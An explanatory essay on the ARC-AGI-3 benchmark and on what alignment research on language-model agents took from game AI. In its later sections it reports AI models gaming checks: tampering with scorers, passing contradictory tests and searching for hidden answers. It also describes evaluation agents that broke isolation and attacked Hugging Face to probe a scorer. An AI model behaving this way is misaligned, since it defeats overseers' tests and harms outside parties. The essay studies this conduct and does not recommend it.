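François Chollet, who had been unimpressed by milestones like the one in Dota 2, had already distinguished skill at a task from intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill at any one task proves little, he argued, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or practice. OpenAI Five gained its skill from 45,000 years of Dota play, and a language model can gain skill from the text it was trained on.

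If two players of the fruit game both catch nineteen of twenty pieces, they are equally skilled. By Chollet's definition, though, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge. Legg and Hutter's earlier formula also favoured fast learners.

Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), originally consisted of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is different, so memorising answers doesn't help. But a laboratory can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet and his colleagues conclude that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received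 grids of numbers with no mention of ARC, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

### A game without instructions

The foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a square. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and that "your goal is to win", but not what winning involves. The model has to discover what the objects do, what ends a level, and how to get there.

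The designers tried to make reading useless by leaving out words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, collide and fall. Each game is named with a four-character code, because a descriptive title might give away the goal. To check novelty, the designers counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also wanted random button presses to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although a game's first level, which serves as a tutorial, may be easier.

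Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and uses the last 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. This is a bigger change between training and test than in CoinRun, where the same generator made both sets of levels.

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the candidate games, with about ten people on each, and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that at least two people completed each game, not that every player did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that all ten players finished one public game but only two of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts,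 or 42%.

### Counting actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs on first meeting a game. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI used, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the level score as

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 therefore scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text around it also gives the maximum as 115%.) Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

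Later levels weigh more, because they combine what the earlier ones taught. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, and an AI matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here, so excellent play on early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

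The squaring makes scores hard to interpret. An AI that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, and so might one that played perfectly but got stuck near the end of many games. The baseline was originally the second-best human player on each level, but one lucky run could distort it, so in April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two when the number is even. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level, which few people do across a whole game. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

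### From 0.5% to 99.9%

At launch, the best language model on the semi-private set was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. A much simpler program had scored 12.58% in a preview competition the summer before, though on only three hidden games. It was a small neural network that used reinforcement learning to learn which actions would change the screen, then tried those.

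ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two newer models, along with the reasoning they wrote as they played. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The replays revealed a common failure that an Atari agent's final score could not have shown, which the foundation called "True Local Effect, False World Model". A model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

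Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow until summer. Karten (2026) notes in *Continual Harness* that the best verified score at the end of June was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between moves.

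### What the harness threw away

Most current models write out private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result and found that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out much of the game again at each move.

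OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and sells them that way, so a test that removes this reasoning handicaps them in a way that doesn't happen in practice.

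ARC Prize used a plain harness because it wanted every model to play under the same conditions, and because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who wrote the software around it. It had seen how much a custom harness could raise a score. A team at Duke University built one that let a model search its own history of play by writing code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, which the team had not seen when building the harness, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without it.

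That is a good argument against harnesses full of tips for particular games, but it hardly touches OpenAI's two settings, which contain no strategy at all. Human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next as well. On the other side, the standard harness does not leave a model with no memory, since it can write down whatever it wants to keep. What the harness tests, in part, is how well the model chooses what to write. ARC Prize's results for Astra fit this reading:

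| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did much better when it reasoned longer before each move. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, reasoning longer made almost no difference, presumably because it didn't have to work the same things out again.

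ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and calls the second harness a provider adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard scores from the foundation's 4 December results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. For Gemini 4 Argon and both Astra models, the listed score matches the adapter score.

| Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
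|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the standard harness but trails it by about two in the listed scores. Using the same harness for every model can still handicap some more than others, because one company's model may depend more on preserved reasoning than another's. Adapters remove that handicap, but then each model plays with different software. Small differences near 100% are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models.

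### Crediting the model or the system

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to the harness. The 37-point gap is too large for anyone to quote the higher score alone, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* did when it announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark. But the harness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two advantages on the easier public games and still scored only 38.3%. Under the standard harness, the best score also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

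It may be a mistake to credit the result to the model or the harness alone. A language model's weights don't change during a game, so everything it learns about that game is in the text it carries forward, and is lost if the harness deletes that text. In Chollet's sense, then, the model together with its memory acquires the skill, just as a person's intelligence is tested with their memory intact. But when the harness contains advice, part of the understanding belongs to whoever wrote the advice, as it did with the scripted agents that won the BASALT competitions.

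The foundation's 2026 competition shows how much good engineering can achieve with a weaker model. Entrants had to run their systems on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal, but no one won the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 on the running leaderboard with an open model and a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any one component.

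### Results on the public games

Several teams announced near-perfect scores before Astra did, all on the 25 public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They reran any game with a score below 80, using a different model or setting, and counted the better score. Counting the better score raises the average for the same reason as the Atari habit of reporting an agent's best evaluation.

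NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%, completing all 183 public levels. The baseline is close to the 30.16% that ARC Prize lists for Opus 5, but ARC Prize's official scores come from hidden games. If NVIDIA used that figure, it compared a score on the harder hidden games with a score on the easier public ones.

ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard, and it released a program to show why. Like the Brute on Atari, the program is an open-loop policy. It scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, without understanding any of them. Writing a program for the rules and testing it is a sensible way to learn a game, and none of this means that Zeng's or NVIDIA's agents cheated. But the people who built those agents had seen the public games, or could have.

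### Astra's notes

ARC Prize found that Astra, in the notes it wrote while playing, turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. In the last level of a public game called s5i5, which only four of 11 human players finished, it recorded the level number, the direction a central hub was facing, the length of each moving part and which control produced which operation.

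This is much closer to what Lake and colleagues meant by a model of a game than anything researchers found in DQN. It is also better evidence than the decoders provided for OpenAI Five's plans. Under the standard harness, Astra's earlier thinking reaches its later moves mainly through its notes, so the notes almost certainly affect its play. Researchers could test this directly by changing one entry, such as a length, and checking whether Astra's next moves go wrong as they would if it relied on the false entry.

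The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result vindicating and the system impressive. He added that the key question of how robust the ability is remains open, and he expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize is similarly cautious because its games are deterministic and have fixed, closed goals, and it does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence. Its next benchmark, due in early 2027, will require new ideas rather than the discovery of existing rules.

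### Which tests Astra passes

Astra has the highest score and, with some qualifications, also beats people. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, which puts it ahead on the measure Chollet cares about, the number of actions needed to learn something new. But it had no time limit, while people had about twenty minutes a game. It also cost far more. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 a game, while testers earned about $130 for a session of around nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished.

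Astra also worked out the goal without being told, which earlier agents hardly ever had to do. No one told it what would end a level, and it had no running score to follow. It did know from the prompt that there was something to win and from the harness which level it had reached, and the easy first level gave it an example of success before the hard ones. A person opening a puzzle game for the first time has about the same help, so this seems a fair test. It is still easier than finding a purpose in a game that may not have one, such as Minecraft.

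ARC-AGI-3 gives less evidence about whether Astra's understanding holds up when a game changes. New levels combine mechanics in new ways, so a memorised list of moves would fail, but the agent keeps learning throughout and each level builds on the last. The altered Atari games were a stricter test. A comparable experiment would let Astra finish a game, reverse one of the rules without telling it, and count how many actions it takes based on the old rule before it notices the change.

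The games don't test whether a player can pursue new goals, because each has one way to win and the score rewards nothing else. A player with a good model of s5i5 should be able to lose it as slowly as possible, or finish with the hub facing a chosen direction. Lake and colleagues proposed eleven goals of this kind for *Frostbite*. Astra can at least read such a request, and its notes contain the kind of information it would need to carry it out.

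## 2022 to 2026: what alignment research on language-model agents took from games

People could tell DQN and the CoinRun agent what they wanted only through rewards. A language model can read a request and usually explain it, yet alignment researchers still describe its failures in much the same terms as those of game agents. Three ideas seem to have carried over from games: a task is a score, misbehaviour is a gap between the score and what people intended, and an agent's goal is whatever its behaviour maximises. The similarity could be a coincidence, or both fields could have taken the ideas from elsewhere, so shared authors, citations and borrowed definitions are better evidence of what came from games.

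### Scores that owe little to games

Researchers treated tasks as scores before the video game benchmarks existed. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to DARPA's shared tasks and automatic scoring, which began in 1987. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers now train coding models in a similar way. The model gets a real software project and a description of a fault, and it earns a reward if its repair passes hidden tests. This has the same form as training on an Atari score, but researchers could have arrived at it from DARPA's speech contests alone.

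Companies still use benchmark scores to show what their models can do. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models released in 2025. Only one company reported a result for 63.2% of those benchmarks, so readers could not use those results to compare rival companies' models, which is what benchmarks are for.

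Lotfi and colleagues object to using this method in safety research without checking that it works there. A transcribed word is correct or incorrect regardless of who judges it, but people have to agree on criteria before they can judge whether a system is aligned or safe. The gridworlds of 2017 avoided this difficulty because their designers wrote the hidden true score themselves.

### The gap between score and intention

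The second idea can be clearly traced to games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) takes the term "specification gaming" and its definition from a 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues, which drew many of its examples from games and simulations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites the same article.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* borrows from games more directly, rerunning the 2017 gridworlds with the grid drawn in text characters. The prompt lists the actions the model can take but gives no information about the goal or the rewards. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps.

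| Gridworld | Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Boat race, told to complete laps | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 6.8 | 22.0 |

The paper presents these results as specification gaming without training on the task, but some of them look more like confusion. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow, as the 2017 agents had. A boat that raced properly for 50 steps would earn 25 × 3 − 50 = 25 points of visible reward, so GPT-5-mini did badly on the visible score too. In the absent supervisor environment, the older agents had learned to take the forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. The language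 models took it either way, which suggests they didn't know about the penalty.

In an environment that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score by accident. It mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

The training experiments are better evidence of gaming. When the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward, that reward rose, but hidden performance didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough from the start to find a rewarding routine and settled into it before trying anything safer.

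*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventures that applies the same idea to stories. The player reads each scene, picks the next action from a list and earns points for achievements in the story. The researchers had language models label more than half a million scenes for ethical violations such as deception, for gains in power and for harm to other characters' wellbeing, so they could compare an agent's points with its conduct.

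"Do the Rewards Justify the Means?" (2023) found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically in text-based games. Agents trained to collect points tended to behave worse, while instructions to act morally made language models less harmful but usually lowered their scores. Some agents still improved on both measures. Part of the trade-off comes from the games' writers, who decided when betrayal would earn points. A model may also betray a fictional ally because it is playing a ruthless character, which is weak evidence of how it would treat a real person.

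### Cheating on coding tasks

Coding tasks are a more realistic test, because developers train and sell models to do them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that some AI models given software and research problems tampered with the scoring or found an existing answer instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a second set, including in every run of one task. o3 could see the whole scoring function in the second set, which may have prompted the cheating, but those tasks may also have been harder.

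METR had to read individual runs to tell cheating from skill. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to report that 7 is not prime. Models were told to follow the written instructions over the tests, so an honest model would score 0% and any pass was a violation. Like the lazy opponent in *Pong*, the altered tests separate two things that normally go together, in this case passing the tests and following the instructions.

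With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from large software projects and on 2.9% of short programming problems. In a second version, each task contained two tests that contradicted each other. The wording of the prompt then made a large difference on the short problems, and an option to stop and ask for a person made a large difference on the software projects:

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
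|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Software projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Software projects, with an option to stop and ask for a person | 9% | 12% |

METR had much less success with instructions. When told to solve a task as intended, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs under each wording. The different tasks may explain the contrast. Another possibility is that METR's instructions only ruled out cheating, while the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* told the model to stop and explain which tests were wrong. The option to ask for a person had a similar effect on the OpenAI models, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

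If training on scores causes cheating, as it did with the boat that circled in *CoastRunners*, more of that training should produce more cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a sales assistant short of its quota can record a sale that doesn't count, and in another, a customer service assistant can avoid sending its rating link to angry customers. The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the later model cheated more often, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Some of this increase reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

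Thaman tested 13 models on longer tasks that they could solve honestly, and their cheating rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Of two DeepSeek models with the same initial training, one cheated in 0.6% of cases and the other, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Removing opportunities for shortcuts reduced cheating by 87.7% without lowering the models' success at the tasks, so much of the cheating had been unnecessary.

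Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Gui tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 difficult repairs to large software projects, after removing the answers from the test environment. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at least once instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks.

### What the agents of July 2026 were after

The largest known case began in July 2026 as a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) described the incident as an extended form of reward hacking.

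OpenAI let outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. This roughly fits the findings of studies of cheating on hard or impossible tasks.

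Other details fit less well with the picture of an agent maximising its score. The agents could already produce answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they kept working because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained them. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. OpenAI Five's heroes had made similar sacrifices in Dota 2, but training had given them a shared reward. METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, so it does not show whether anything comparable happened here. METR also used AI models to analyse much of the material, and it says these are often unreliable.

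### Measuring whether behaviour serves a goal

The third idea, that a goal is whatever an agent's behaviour maximises, has mixed origins. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people can usefully treat a system as having aims if doing so explains its behaviour. Its concern about misdirected goals comes from writers such as Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008, four years before the Arcade Learning Environment, that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The paper also cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), published after the first DQN paper but before alignment researchers made much use of games.

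The connection to games is mainly through the researchers involved. Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar also co-wrote Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization*, which repeated Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment. Shane Legg, whose formula for intelligence informed the Atari benchmark, co-wrote an earlier measure of agency that Kenton and colleagues criticise.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent more narrowly than game researchers do, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's chance of getting it is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. If the cheese is then usually on the left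 and the mouse has had time to learn this, a mouse that switches to going left was going right because of the cheese, while one that keeps going right doesn't meet the definition, even if it often got the cheese before.

Most trained game policies are not agents by this definition. The CoinRun policy kept running to the right after the coin moved because its weights were fixed once training ended. The training process qualifies as an agent, since it would have produced a different policy if the coin had been elsewhere. A language model is harder to classify because its weights are also fixed, but it may change its plan when someone tells it that the cheese has moved.

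MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better someone could predict a policy π by assuming that it pursues a goal U than by assuming that it acts at random:

MEG_U(π) = max_{π\*} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π\*(D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D of the policy π, each with n_D options, and π\*(D) is the probability that a model policy π\* gives to the option π chose, given what π could observe. Each π\* is the most random policy that achieves a particular level of success at U. The formula uses whichever π\* predicts π best, so it doesn't assume that π is good at pursuing its goal.

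Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes to that side 80% of the time. The best model policy also goes there 80% of the time, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A policy that picks a side at random gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options, and so would a mouse that always avoided it, because both patterns are equally unlikely to happen by chance.

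MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the situations in which researchers observe the policy, citing the CoinRun work. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would have had the same MEG, because every policy did equally well at both. MEG also depends on which goals researchers think to test. If researchers had measured the agents of July 2026 only against each agent's own task, the agents that volunteered to sacrifice their tasks would have seemed to have little purpose.

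Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose co-authors include Rohin Shah of BASALT, ask instead whether a model makes full use of its abilities:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result, and R_random is the result of acting at random. R_able is the result the model could achieve if it used its abilities fully, which the researchers estimate from its performance on separate parts of the task. The formula has the same form as the human-normalised Atari score, with R_able in place of the human tester's score. For example, a model has a goal-directedness of 2/3 if its towers average 17 cm, towers built by random choices average 15 cm, and its abilities would allow 18 cm.

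The tests described blocks in text. A model could measure a block's height only roughly, but as often as it liked. Most of the eight models tested did not fully use their abilities. All of them measured each block more often when height was the whole task than when it was the first step in building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

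These results seem to conflict with the studies of cheating, in which models tried hard to score well. But the models in the block tests were older, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. They also measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and a model that had learned in training to finish quickly may have been pursuing speed instead.

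*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that an agent may fail because it lacks ability rather than a goal. The agent in that study coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Similarly, the agent in Langosco and colleagues' earlier key game headed for on-screen pictures of keys it already held.

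### Breaking a rule knowingly

METR contrasts its findings with *CoastRunners*, where the agent had no general knowledge of boats or races and so could not have known that it was cheating. After o3 had planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 defended its actions. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, and it often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

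Game research is a poor guide to stopping language-model agents from cheating. Researchers who had agents learn from human comparisons, or who built BASALT, were trying to convey what people wanted, but with o3, better communication would have solved only part of the problem. Giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for a person reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%, and game researchers had nothing like this option. A model's written reasoning can also reveal that it is cheating, but METR warns that if developers penalise the cheating they detect, the model may learn to hide it.

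The game experiments are a better guide to when cheating happens. In both cases, training on a score strengthens whatever raises it, and shortcuts become more common when doing the task as intended brings little reward. But for tests of finished models, CoinRun may be a closer comparison than *CoastRunners*. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations, so they must have learned to cheat during training. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that did not exist, much as the CoinRun agent ran to where the coin used to be. Gui similarly calls the search for answers a learned shortcut.

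The July agents' interest in the scorer could also be a sign that they pursued reward for its own sake, which game agents never showed. Paul Christiano had argued that training would favour this in systems that understand the world well enough. The incident can't settle whether the agents were reward optimizers in Alex Turner's sense, because many of them had impossible tasks and so never had to choose between completing the task and getting the reward.
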